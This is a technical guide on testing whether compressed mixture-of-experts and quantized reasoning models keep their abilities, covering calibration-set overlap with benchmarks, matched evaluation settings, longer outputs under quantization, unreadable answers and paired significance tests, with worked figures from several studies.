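A calibration set is the sample text that guides compression. If it comes from the tests in the suite, the compressed model may do better on the suite than on other questions of the same kind. A tester therefore needs to know where the calibration text came from and whether the original model trained on the test problems.

### How a calibration set can favor a test

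EASY-EP, the pruning method in the example study, ranks experts by how much they contribute to DeepSeek-R1's own responses. Putting a test question in the calibration set raises the scores of the experts used to answer it, so the method is more likely to keep them, even though it never uses an answer key.

Suppose pruning will keep 128 experts in a layer, and the last place will go to either expert A or expert B. Over 24 calibration questions, A scores 10.0 and B scores 10.3. The 25th question, about an unusual chemical reaction, adds 0.5 to A's score and nothing to B's, so A stays and B is removed. If that question is also in the test, the pruned model has kept an expert that helps answer it, but it may have lost the experts for equally unusual topics that the calibration set missed. The overlap has this effect even if R1's response to the question was wrong.

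A calibration set can also favor a test even if they share no questions, because questions from one source tend to have the same format and style. Experts that handle four-option questions well will score highly on a calibration set full of them, but this does little to help a user who asks open questions.

An earlier version of the paper by Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of calibration text. Its AIME result for the standard method, 80.67%, is slightly higher than the 79.17% in the current version. In each case, they kept 128 experts per layer:

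| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and R1's responses | 80.67% | 61.11% | 70.12% |
| R1's responses only | 77.33% | 59.28% | 70.10% |
| Questions and reference answers | 75.33% | 53.89% | 67.98% |
| Questions only | 66.00% | 50.90% | 70.81% |
| Pre-training text from the same field | 29.33% | 38.32% | 66.16% |

Replacing R1's responses with the correct answers lowered all three scores. The method apparently works best when the calibration text resembles what the model will write during the test, including its long reasoning. That is a good reason to calibrate on realistic tasks, but it also means a calibration set can suit one test particularly well.

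### Where the example study's calibration sets came from

Dong and colleagues drew 25 examples for each domain:

| Domain | Calibration source | Test | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2023 | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT February 2025 | None |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v3 | LiveCodeBench, dates not given | Probably none |
| Science | GPQA Main | GPQA Diamond | Probably about 11 |
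| Medicine | USMLE development set | USMLE questions | Should be none |
| Finance | FinanceIQ development set | 1,000 FinanceIQ questions | Should be none |
| Agent tasks | AgentBench operating-system development set | AgentBench operating-system tasks | Should be none |

The compression and test data are most clearly separated in mathematics, where they come from different years. The model pruned with AIME 2023 scored 45.31% on HMMT, compared with 44.38% for the full model. Different people write the AIME and HMMT problems, so pruning did not just fit the model to AIME's style.

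A development set is the part of a dataset that its creators set aside for adjusting a model before testing. It should contain none of the test questions, but it can contain close variants, such as a medical question that describes the same disease in a patient of a different age.

Dong and colleagues don't give the dates of their LiveCodeBench test problems, but almost all of their scores on it are what a test with 167 problems would produce. For instance, 4.19% is 7 out of 167, and 14.97% is 25 out of 167. LiveCodeBench's fifth release added 167 problems, all newer than the ones in version 3. If those are the test problems, none of them were in the calibration set.

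### How much the GPQA overlap could matter

GPQA Main's 448 questions include the 198 Diamond questions, so a random draw of 25 should contain about 11 Diamond questions on average (25 × 198/448). The number would nearly always be between 6 and 16, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in a million. Dong and colleagues do not mention excluding Diamond questions.

Eleven questions are 5.6% of the test. In the worst case, the pruned model answered all 11 correctly only because they were in the calibration set, which raised its score by 5.6 points. That is seven times the reported loss of 0.8 points (from 70.91% to 70.12%).

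The worst case is unrealistic, because the pruned model would probably have answered most of the 11 correctly anyway. A more plausible limit assumes that it got all 11 right because of the overlap. Its score of 70.12% is about 139 correct answers, so it got 128 of the other 187 questions right, or 68.4%. If the full model scored its usual 70.91% on those 187, the real loss would be about 2.5 points.

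The actual effect is probably even smaller. Calibrating on scientific pre-training text, which is unlikely to include many GPQA questions, still gave 66.16%. The 4-point advantage of calibrating on GPQA Main also includes any benefit from the question format and R1's written reasoning. Pruning for mathematics worked well with no shared questions, so the method doesn't depend on overlap.

The overlap therefore doesn't overturn the finding that pruning for science preserves most of the GPQA score. But it means the 0.8-point loss can't be relied on to that precision, especially by someone who has set a limit of 1 point. Drawing the 25 examples from the 250 Main questions that are not in Diamond would resolve this uncertainty, and would take only one more pruning run and one more test.

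### Calibration decides which abilities survive

Overlap changes the GPQA score by a few points at most, while choosing calibration examples from the wrong field can lower scores by tens of points. When Dong and colleagues pruned R1 using only mathematics examples, the model kept its AIME score, but its score on the agent tasks fell from 40.51% to 3.47% (5 of 144 tasks). With general web text as the calibration data, the pruned model scored 0 on both AIME and LiveCodeBench.

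The earlier version of the paper also tested each pruned model on the other fields:

| Examples used for pruning | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.08% | 63.32% | 70.91% |
| Mathematics | 80.67% | 46.11% | 46.91% |
| Coding | 38.00% | 61.11% | 39.90% |
| Science | 64.64% | 53.59% | 70.12% |

Pruning for science preserved most of the model's mathematics score, but pruning for mathematics lowered its science score by 24 points. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, the science test, so the drop removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing.

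The study's single-domain scores come from six separate models, so the 79.17% on AIME, 91.67% on the USMLE questions and 37.92% on the agent tasks each belong to a different model. An average over the six doesn't describe the performance of any one of them. To get all the single-domain scores, a company would have to store six half-size models, which take up about three times as much storage space as the original, and send each request to the right one.

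Other researchers have found similar effects with different models. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, introduced a pruning method that, like EASY-EP, combines gating scores with the size of each expert's output.

EASY-EP sums these scores over all tokens, while REAP averages them over only the tokens for which the router chose the expert. REAP can therefore keep a specialized expert that is rarely used but has a large effect when active, but only if the calibration text activates it.

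Lasby and colleagues compared two calibration sets: C4, a large collection of general web pages, and evol-codealpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers. Models calibrated on C4 did far worse at generating code, and several scored 0% because they could no longer write coherent output. The C4 models still scored slightly higher on multiple-choice questions than those calibrated on evol-codealpaca, so a tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have preferred them.

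Calibrating on programming data damaged abilities other than coding. After REAP removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B, the model's average coding score fell only from 55.8% to 54.1%, but its multiple-choice average fell from 72.1% to 50.3%.

The coding result also shows that a compressed model can do well on a test that had no influence on its calibration set. Qwen3-30B scored 30.2% on the LiveCodeBench problems both before and after pruning. Those problems date from January to April 2025, while evol-codealpaca came out in 2023.

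Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, ran a more controlled experiment on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used REAP to remove 30% of its experts, then quantized it to about 4 bits per weight. They kept everything the same except the calibration source. These are four of their seven tests:

| Calibration source | GSM8K (word problems) | Math-Hard | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) |
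|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP's official mixture | 88.3% | 53.9% | 71.3% | 14.8% |
| C4 web text | 89.8% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 52.4% |
| Code only | 89.1% | 55.7% | 66.5% | 51.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.6% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 26.4% |

Across calibration sources, scores varied by 26 points on the harder mathematics test but by only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Testing on GSM8K alone would have made the choice of source seem to hardly matter.

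The best source differs between the two coding tests, although both involve writing short Python programs. Web text gave the lowest score on HumanEval and the highest on MBPP. A problem with response format may have affected some of the MBPP scores, and the experiment used only one random seed. Benazir and colleagues recommend the official mixture as the safest default because it avoids the largest failures in a single domain, but its 14.8% on MBPP is the lowest score of all, which casts doubt on that recommendation.

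The subject and style of the calibration text may matter more than its language. In *Expert Calibration Lens for Pruning Mixture of Experts*, Salim, Wu and colleagues observed that calibration sets in different languages can lead to very similar pruning results. This is some evidence against the idea that the mixed-domain R1 lost FinanceIQ points because too few of its examples were in Chinese. But they studied general-purpose calibration, so their finding may not apply to Chinese tax law.

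The choice of calibration data also affects quantization. *Frequency Matters*, by Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), treats it as critical for both quantization and pruning. The risk is probably smaller for quantization at moderate precision, which rounds weights rather than removing them. In the experiments by Benazir and colleagues, removing experts generally did far more damage than 4-bit quantization.

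### Leakage through distillation

Distillation can leak far more about the test than calibration can, because the original model's responses become training data for the smaller student model. If the training questions include the test, those responses are an imperfect answer key. A student that memorized R1's answers to all the GPQA Diamond questions would match R1's score, a recovery of 100%, without learning any science it could apply to new questions. On the USMLE questions, R1's responses would be an answer key about 93% correct.

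Deleting the test questions from the training data isn't enough if the responses stay in, because a reasoning model often restates the problem and works through its details before answering. In the comparison of calibration texts, R1's responses alone worked almost as well as the questions and responses together. That experiment was about pruning, but it shows that the responses carry a lot of information about a type of task.

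Training on questions that only resemble the test is harder to judge. A student model that practices on thousands of old AIME problems may get better at mathematics, at AIME's style of question, or both. To tell which, a tester could train two students on the same amount of data, one with AIME-style problems and the other with other mathematics. If the first scores higher on AIME but not on unfamiliar problems, the extra points come mostly from practice with the format.

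Some people also train a model briefly after pruning it, which carries the same risk but doesn't require questions that resemble the test. In *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, Hyeon and Do (2026) trained compressed models for one pass over 3,000 general texts from C4. Updating all the weights recovered an average of 37.3% of the lost performance across 28 benchmarks. If compression had lowered a score from 80% to 60%, that recovery would raise it to about 67%.

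Hyeon and Do also tried distillation on the same texts, training the compressed model to match the original's predictions for each token. Ordinary training on the texts recovered more performance for the compute it used. These results weaken the case that a compressed model needs training on test-like questions to recover, though they don't measure leakage.

### A procedure for keeping them apart

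The first step is to list every text that influenced the compressed model, including the calibration set, any later training data and the original model's responses to either. The list should give the version and dates of each source, and the random seed for any sample. The example study did not give all of this information, so readers had to work out which LiveCodeBench test set it used from the scores.

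The calibration text should come from a different source than the tests, or at least from an earlier period. A company that wants R1 to write short programs could calibrate on older contest problems and test on ones published after January 2025. Real requests from its own programmers would be even better for calibration, because the aim is to preserve the abilities they need.

Researchers can also choose calibration text without considering the tests. Monaco and colleagues selected samples with the most varied vocabulary, which worked better than random selection on various pruning benchmarks. Some pruning methods need no calibration text. For example, AIMER, which Hyeon and Do used, ranks experts by the size of their weights.

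Different sources can still contain the same questions, so the next step is to search for duplicates. A program can remove punctuation and capital letters, then look for long runs of words that appear in both sets. This misses paraphrases and problems with changed numbers. To find those, the tester can use an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and read the closest matches. With 25 calibration examples and 198 test questions, there are only 4,950 pairs to compare. The search should also cover the original model's responses. If a question appears in both sets, the tester should replace the calibration example and compress the model again.

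The test scores should not decide which calibration set to use, either. If someone tries four sets and keeps the one with the highest score on the suite, the suite has influenced the compression even if that set contains none of the suite's questions. Older problems or separate tests can guide that choice, leaving the suite for the final comparison.

At least one domain in the suite should have no examples in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues calibrated their mixed-domain model on examples from all six of the domains they tested. Its average of 61.47% over the eight datasets, compared with 67.20% for the full model, is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a seventh. Adding a law exam or a translation test would give some idea of how compression affects abilities that nobody tried to preserve.

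Finally, the tester should run the whole suite on one compressed model, the same file that users will get. In the example study, that means using the mixed-domain scores. If the company later compresses the model again with different examples, even to the same size, it needs to repeat the tests because the result is a new model.

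## Run the original and the compressed model under the same conditions

Taking the original model's score from a paper or leaderboard is risky even if the test version matches, because two testers can get quite different scores from the same model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers of about 20 open reasoning models used to measure performance on AIME 2024. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

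Such differences can make a model look better than it is. Open-RS is a set of three models trained further from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all the models under the same conditions, they found no statistically significant gain. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7% and the Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

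### What to fix and report

| Setting | What to keep the same and report |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact wording, any worked examples, and the chat template (the markers that show a model where each turn begins and ends) |
| Sampling | Temperature and top-p |
| Token limit | The number, and whether it covers only the output or the question too |
| Runs | How many times each model answers each question |
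| Answer extraction | The rules or code that find the final answer and compare it with the correct one |
| Serving software | The name and version of the program that runs the model, and of the harness |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips |

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied most of these settings one at a time, using models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Varying temperature between 0 and 1 changed average scores by up to 15 points across AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. Varying top-p, which rules out the least likely tokens, changed the scores by up to 8 points. Leaving out the chat template lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions.

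One model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both of the harnesses the researchers compared. Another scored 22.2% with one harness and 17.7% with the other. The researchers describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, so this 4.5-point gap is unusually large, but with only three runs per harness it could be partly chance.

They also ran the same models on five computer clusters, and the AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Different chips add up long sums in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and so everything it writes afterwards. But these changes should raise the score about as often as they lower it, so some of the 8 points probably comes from ordinary variation between runs.

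A compression study can't always use the same hardware for both models, since the aim is often to run the compressed one on a smaller machine. Dong and colleagues ran their accuracy tests on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has enough memory for the full DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits. A tester without such a server can run the compressed model on both the original's hardware and the smaller machine, to see how much the score changes for reasons other than compression.

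### Whether quantized models write longer answers

Even identical settings can put a compressed model at a disadvantage if it needs more tokens to reach the same answer. Three studies have measured output length under quantization.

Liu and colleagues found that when quantization reduced accuracy only slightly, for instance with 4-bit weights, outputs were about as long as the original model's. Outputs were longer with 3-bit weights, or with 4 bits for the weights, the activations and the stored record of earlier tokens, and the increase was largest in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantized models do not produce longer outputs is true only of the milder settings.

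Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found a much larger increase in output length in a model of the same size. They quantized it to 3 bits with AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, its average output grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400, while its score fell from 85.6% to 47.0%.

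The effect of quantization depended on both the method and the model's size. With GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error, the same model scored 71.6% at 3 bits and wrote 6,800 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model quantized to 3 bits with AWQ lost 4 points on average over five tests and wrote 14% more. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, the largest losses in accuracy tended to come with the largest increases in output length.

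*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the number of reasoning tokens increased for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, on six reasoning tests. With 4-bit weights, the count grew by 4% to 14% on average for most methods, and by about 43% with plain rounding. With 3-bit weights, it grew by 19% to 60% for the larger model and by 25% to 292% for the smaller one.

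A compressed model can also keep its score but write more. Compressed to 3 bits with GPTQ, Qwen3-30B averaged 74.7% accuracy on the six tests, against 74.8% for the original, but its reasoning was 19% longer. The increase was generally larger on questions that the original had answered correctly, so it doesn't come only from long failed attempts.

In all three studies, output length changed little or moderately at 4 bits and much more at 3 bits, especially in small models. The results differ on whether a model that keeps its accuracy also keeps its output length. Liu and colleagues compared lengths in a chart, where an increase of 5% or 10% is easy to miss. With 4-bit weights, Lotfi and colleagues found changes ranging from 4% shorter to 16% longer, which is consistent with both of the other studies.

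Their settings were not the same, however:

| Study | Temperature | Token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.6 | 32,768 output tokens |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 0.6 | Not stated, but one model averaged 38,793 tokens on LiveCodeBench |
| Lian and colleagues | 0 | Not stated, but one model averaged 61,590 tokens on LiveCodeBench |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.6, or 0.2 for LiveCodeBench | 32K tokens, including the question |

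Liu and colleagues capped outputs at 32,768 tokens, which hides part of any increase in length, because an output that would have run to 60,000 tokens counts as 32,768. Lian and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which may have exaggerated the increase, because a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. Dong and colleagues did not report output lengths, so we don't know whether pruning made DeepSeek-R1 write more.

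### Right answers that the model abandons

Lotfi and colleagues also sorted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's errors on MATH-500 by cause. They classified an error as overthinking if the model reached the correct answer at some point but did not give it as its final answer. The original made 72 errors, 19 of them (26%) from overthinking. After 3-bit quantization with AWQ, it made 265 errors, 139 of them (52%) from overthinking.

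One problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The quantized model also computed 255, but then tried other interpretations of "eight-digit" and never gave a final answer.

GPT-5 did most of the sorting, and its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time on a sample. It was prompted to choose "overthinking" whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. The 52% may therefore include responses whose reasoning contained the right number but didn't justify it.

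To find out why quantization has this effect, Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same text and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over every possible next token v, where p(v) is the probability the original model assigns to v and q(v) is the probability the quantized model assigns to it. D is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every token. The average divergence was highest for tokens such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", and lowest for digits and mathematical symbols. It was also much higher where the original model's next-token prediction was uncertain.

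A small rounding error matters most at those uncertain points. Suppose it multiplies the odds of "wait" by 1.5. A 50% probability of "wait" then rises to 60%, while a 0.1% probability rises only to 0.15%. A long solution has many uncertain points, and each extra "wait" can start another round of checking.

### How a token limit turns longer reasoning into wrong answers

When a model reaches the token limit, the harness cuts off its output, and a response without a final answer counts as wrong. Suppose an original model solves 24 of 30 AIME problems. The compressed model would solve the same 24, but it needs 30% more tokens for each:

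| Problems solved by the original | Tokens the original needs | Tokens the compressed model needs | Within a limit of 32,768? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8,000 | 10,400 | Both |
| 6 | 16,000 | 20,800 | Both |
| 3 | 24,000 | 31,200 | Both |
| 3 | 28,000 | 36,400 | Only the original |

The original scores 80% and the compressed model 70%, although compression has not made it worse at mathematics. Both would score 80% with a limit of 40,000 tokens.

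The right token limit depends on the claim being tested. If a company will cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, its users will see the 10-point loss, and the test should include it. To find out what the compressed model can still do, the tester needs a limit that neither model often reaches.

A tester can answer both questions with one set of runs. The tester runs the models with a high length limit and records the length of every response. To get the score at any lower limit, the tester counts longer responses as wrong. This works because the limit normally isn't part of a model's input, so the model would have written the same text up to the cutoff.

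A higher token limit does not always help. Liu and colleagues and Lotfi and colleagues both tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 3-bit quantization with AWQ. On MATH-500, it scored 48.8% in the study with the 32,768-token limit and 47.0% in the study that allowed longer outputs. A few thousand more tokens apparently would not have recovered most of the lost answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that long responses were more often wrong even when the model had finished them, so a tester can't assume that every truncated response would have reached the correct answer.

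### When an unreadable answer looks like lost knowledge

A model can also produce the right answer in a form that the harness can't parse. It might write "the second option" when the harness requires a letter, or omit the required box around its answer. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model got the answers wrong or only formatted them wrong, unless the score is well below what random guessing would get.

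When Dong and colleagues kept 64 randomly chosen experts per layer in DeepSeek-R1, the model scored 0% on both the USMLE questions and FinanceIQ. Guessing would have earned about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model almost never gave a readable answer, and it can't be used to measure how much medical knowledge the model lost.

The same pruning method left the model with 26.09% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model may have been better at following GPQA's format, or the harness may have extracted a letter from meaningless text. Some harnesses also pick an option at random when they can't find an answer, which would give about the same score even if the model wrote nothing. Dong and colleagues do not describe how they extracted answers, so their GPQA score doesn't show that the model kept more scientific knowledge than medical knowledge.

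Some of the paper's scores for other pruning methods may also be copying mistakes. For DeepSeek-R1 with 64 experts chosen by gating scores alone, one table gives 20.20% on GPQA and another gives 46.83%. DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3-0324 match to the hundredth of a point on four scores for these simpler methods.

Unreadable answers could also explain some of the paper's more important results. If the mixed-domain R1 were as accurate as the original whenever it gave a readable answer, a 29% rate of unreadable answers would explain its entire 24-point loss on FinanceIQ. With 64 experts chosen for medicine, R1 scored 26.63% on the USMLE questions, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 84.57% after the same kind of pruning. This gap fits the researchers' suspicion that pruning mainly damages a reasoning model's ability to write long responses.

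Format failures can affect the original too. In the study by Lian and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 0% on LiveCodeBench at full precision because its output did not match the format the harness expected. Six of the seven quantized versions also scored 0%, so a table of score drops would show no damage. The full-precision model got 73.3% on AIME 2025 but only 44% on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, which suggests another format problem. One 3-bit version scored 53% on GSM8K, but this is weak evidence that quantization improved the model's arithmetic.

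A tester can usually find such failures by grading both models' saved responses again with more tolerant rules. If the score rises a lot, the strict rules were rejecting good answers. A person should also read some of the responses that the grader still can't parse, without knowing which model wrote them.

Unreadable answers should still count as wrong in the main score, because a user or another program may not be able to use them either. The tester should also report them separately. Accuracy on readable answers alone is less reliable for comparing models, because a model's unreadable answers may be mostly to the hardest questions.

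### What to log

| What to log | How to measure it | What an increase suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated outputs | Count the outputs that the serving software stopped at the limit | The model needs more tokens, or is stuck |
| Loops | Search for long passages that repeat many times, especially near the end | A higher limit will probably not help |
| Unreadable answers | Count the finished outputs from which the harness extracted no answer | The model has a format problem, or its text has become incoherent |
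| Tokens per correct answer | Divide all output tokens, including those in wrong answers, by the number of correct answers | Each useful answer costs more |

Searching for identical passages doesn't detect when a model repeats an idea in different words. Lian and colleagues therefore split the reasoning into steps and used an embedding model to find steps with nearly the same meaning. On MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, 3-bit quantization with GPTQ increased the share of repeated steps for many problems.

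Tokens per correct answer combines accuracy and length in one number. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it was about 6,000 (5,156 tokens per problem divided by an accuracy of 0.856). After 3-bit quantization with AWQ, it rose to 49,900, about eight times as high, although accuracy fell by less than half.

Longer answers can also cancel out the speed gained from compression. According to Lian and colleagues, a model with 4-bit weights typically generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original. But Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to complete a set of varied reasoning tasks at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds for the original. Dong and colleagues measured 2.99 times the original throughput for pruned DeepSeek-R1, but for outputs of a fixed length. If the pruned model wrote 30% more tokens per answer, it would produce about 2.3 times as many answers as the original in the same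 time.

### Whether to retune the settings for the compressed model

Developers usually recommend a temperature and prompt that suit the original model, and the compressed model might do better with different ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the sampling settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. A company that switches to the compressed model can also change its settings, so a drop in score that disappears at a new temperature may not matter to that company.

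Lotfi and colleagues showed that a small change to how a compressed model generates text can recover lost accuracy. Before the model chose each token, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 tokens that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", to make it less likely to write them. On MATH-500, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 3 bits with AWQ from 47.0% to 61.2% and reduced its overthinking errors from 139 to 58. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

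The penalty also helps the original, however, so using it only on the compressed model makes compression look less harmful than it is. These are the losses from 3-bit quantization with AWQ, in points averaged over five tests:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty on the compressed model only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Distilled R1, 14 billion parameters | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
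| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 6.1 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

For the two larger models, the loss is greatest when both versions get the penalty. These figures are somewhat unreliable because Lotfi and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths and reported the one with the best test score. Choosing the best of eight noisy results can raise a score by a point or two even if the penalty has no effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average gain of 6.2 points at 3 bits is probably too large to explain that way.

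Other ways to shorten the reasoning can lower accuracy. When Lian and colleagues told a 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps, it used 30% fewer tokens on MBPP, but its score fell from 90% to 81%. Discouraging the model from reusing any token that had already appeared also shortened its reasoning on AIME 2025, but often clearly reduced its accuracy.

The main comparison should use the original's recommended settings for both models, since calling the models equivalent normally means that the compressed one can replace the original without other changes. A second comparison can show how much of any lost score would be recovered by tuning the settings. For that comparison, the tester should try the same number of settings on each model, choose the best ones using questions outside the suite, and report the results separately.

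The company that wants DeepSeek-R1 to write short programs specified the same settings for both models, so its claim fails if the pruned model meets the 3-point limit only at a different temperature. The company can still use the retuned model, but it should first tune the original the same way and compare the two on new problems.

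## Test whether a difference in score is larger than the noise

DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.08% on AIME 2024 with all its experts and 79.17% with half of them. The pruned model may be better at these problems, or the difference may be noise. To judge which is more likely, a tester has to know how much the scores of two equally good models would differ by chance.

### Data noise and prediction noise

A score varies by chance for two reasons. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since a different set of 30 contest problems might be easier or harder for the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. That is the right view for anyone who will use the model on other problems, but someone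 who cares only about the 30 problems in the test can ignore data noise.

The two kinds of noise add up in a simple way. Let u be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and p the average of u over all questions of that type. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then:

data variance = mean of (u − p)² = mean of u² − p²

prediction variance = mean of u(1 − u) = p − mean of u²

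total variance = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The total depends only on the average score, but the split depends on the model. These three models all score 50%:

| The model's chance of a correct answer | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the questions, 0% on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 50% on every question | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

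The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true average. For N questions, each run K times, it is:

SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N]

Extra runs reduce only the prediction noise, while extra questions reduce both.

Prediction noise alone can be large on a small test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across runs, with the largest spread on AIME 2024. They call this spread a standard deviation, but if results on the test's 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points (√(0.25/30)), so the highest figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 10 runs.

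Dong and colleagues' 32 runs easily meet that standard. 77.08% is therefore a fairly precise measure of how R1 does on this test, though the test has only 30 problems.

### Compare the models question by question

When both models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the data noise cancels out. For models A and B, the variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

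The covariance, Cov(A, B), increases as the two models succeed and fail on the same questions more often. A tester who treats the scores as independent leaves out this term and usually overestimates the noise.

With one run per model, the calculation needs only the flips, which are questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the share of questions that only the original gets right, and c the share that only the compressed model gets right. The difference on each question is 1, −1 or 0. Its mean is b − c and the mean of its square is b + c, so:

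SE of the difference = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / N]

Suppose the original model scores 80% on 1,000 questions and the compressed model scores 79%. On 55 of the questions, only the original is right, and on another 45, only the compressed model is right. The paired standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, while treating the scores as independent would give 1.8 points.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of this comparison, a one-sided McNemar test. If compression did no harm, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of at least 55 heads in 100 tosses, which is 18%, so the one-point loss could easily be luck. On a test with 10,000 questions and flips split 550 to 450, the same one-point loss would have a p-value below 0.1%.

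With several runs, the tester can average each model's results on each question and subtract the compressed model's average from the original's. If the original solves a question in four of five runs and the compressed model solves it in three, the difference is 0.2. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N, and it includes both the data noise and the prediction noise that remains after averaging.

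Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much these two steps can help. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, these are the smallest differences that would be significant at the usual 5% level:

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent, one run | 11 points |
| Scores treated as independent, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
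| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging helps so much in the paired analysis because prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise left after pairing, but this depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding test, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, Anthropic suggests scoring it by the probability it assigns to the correct letter. This can remove prediction noise without extra runs. A reasoning model's answer depends on the text it writes beforehand, so the tester has to run it repeatedly.

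### Which of the example study's differences are larger than the noise

Dong and colleagues' paper gives overall scores but not the results for each question, so a reader can't calculate the paired standard errors. Wang's data offer an approximation. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, most tests roughly followed this rule for one run per model:

SE of the difference ≈ √[p(1 − p) / N]

The rule would hold exactly if the two models had the same probability of answering each question correctly and half of each model's variance were prediction noise. The variance from question difficulty would then cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the two halves that are prediction noise would add up to p(1 − p). The rule underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests when models score close to what random guessing would give, but R1's scores are well above that.

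Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For AIME 2024, that is 1.96 × √(0.7708 × 0.2292 / 30), or about 15 points. These are the thresholds for all six domains, with the changes that Dong and colleagues measured after removing half of R1's experts:

| Test | Questions | One-run threshold | Best-case threshold after averaging | Change, pruned for one domain | Change, pruned for all six |
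|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 15.0 | 2.7 | +2.1 | −1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 167 | 7.3 | 3.3 | −2.2 | −5.7 |
| GPQA | 198 | 6.3 | 2.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| USMLE | 1,273 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| FinanceIQ | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.1 | −3.3 | −24.2 |
| AgentBench | 144 | 8.0 | 3.6 | −2.6 | −6.3 |

The paper doesn't state the counts for LiveCodeBench and AgentBench, but its scores fit 167 and 144 questions.

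The one-run thresholds are too strict because the researchers averaged several runs. The best-case column divides each threshold by the square root of the number of runs (32 for AIME and an assumed five for every other test). That is correct only if pairing removed all the data noise, so the right threshold is probably between the two columns.

Among the models pruned for one domain, only the FinanceIQ loss is larger than its one-run threshold, although in the best case the USMLE loss is too. The AIME gain is within the noise in both cases, so the 103% recovery is not good evidence that pruning improved the model's mathematics.

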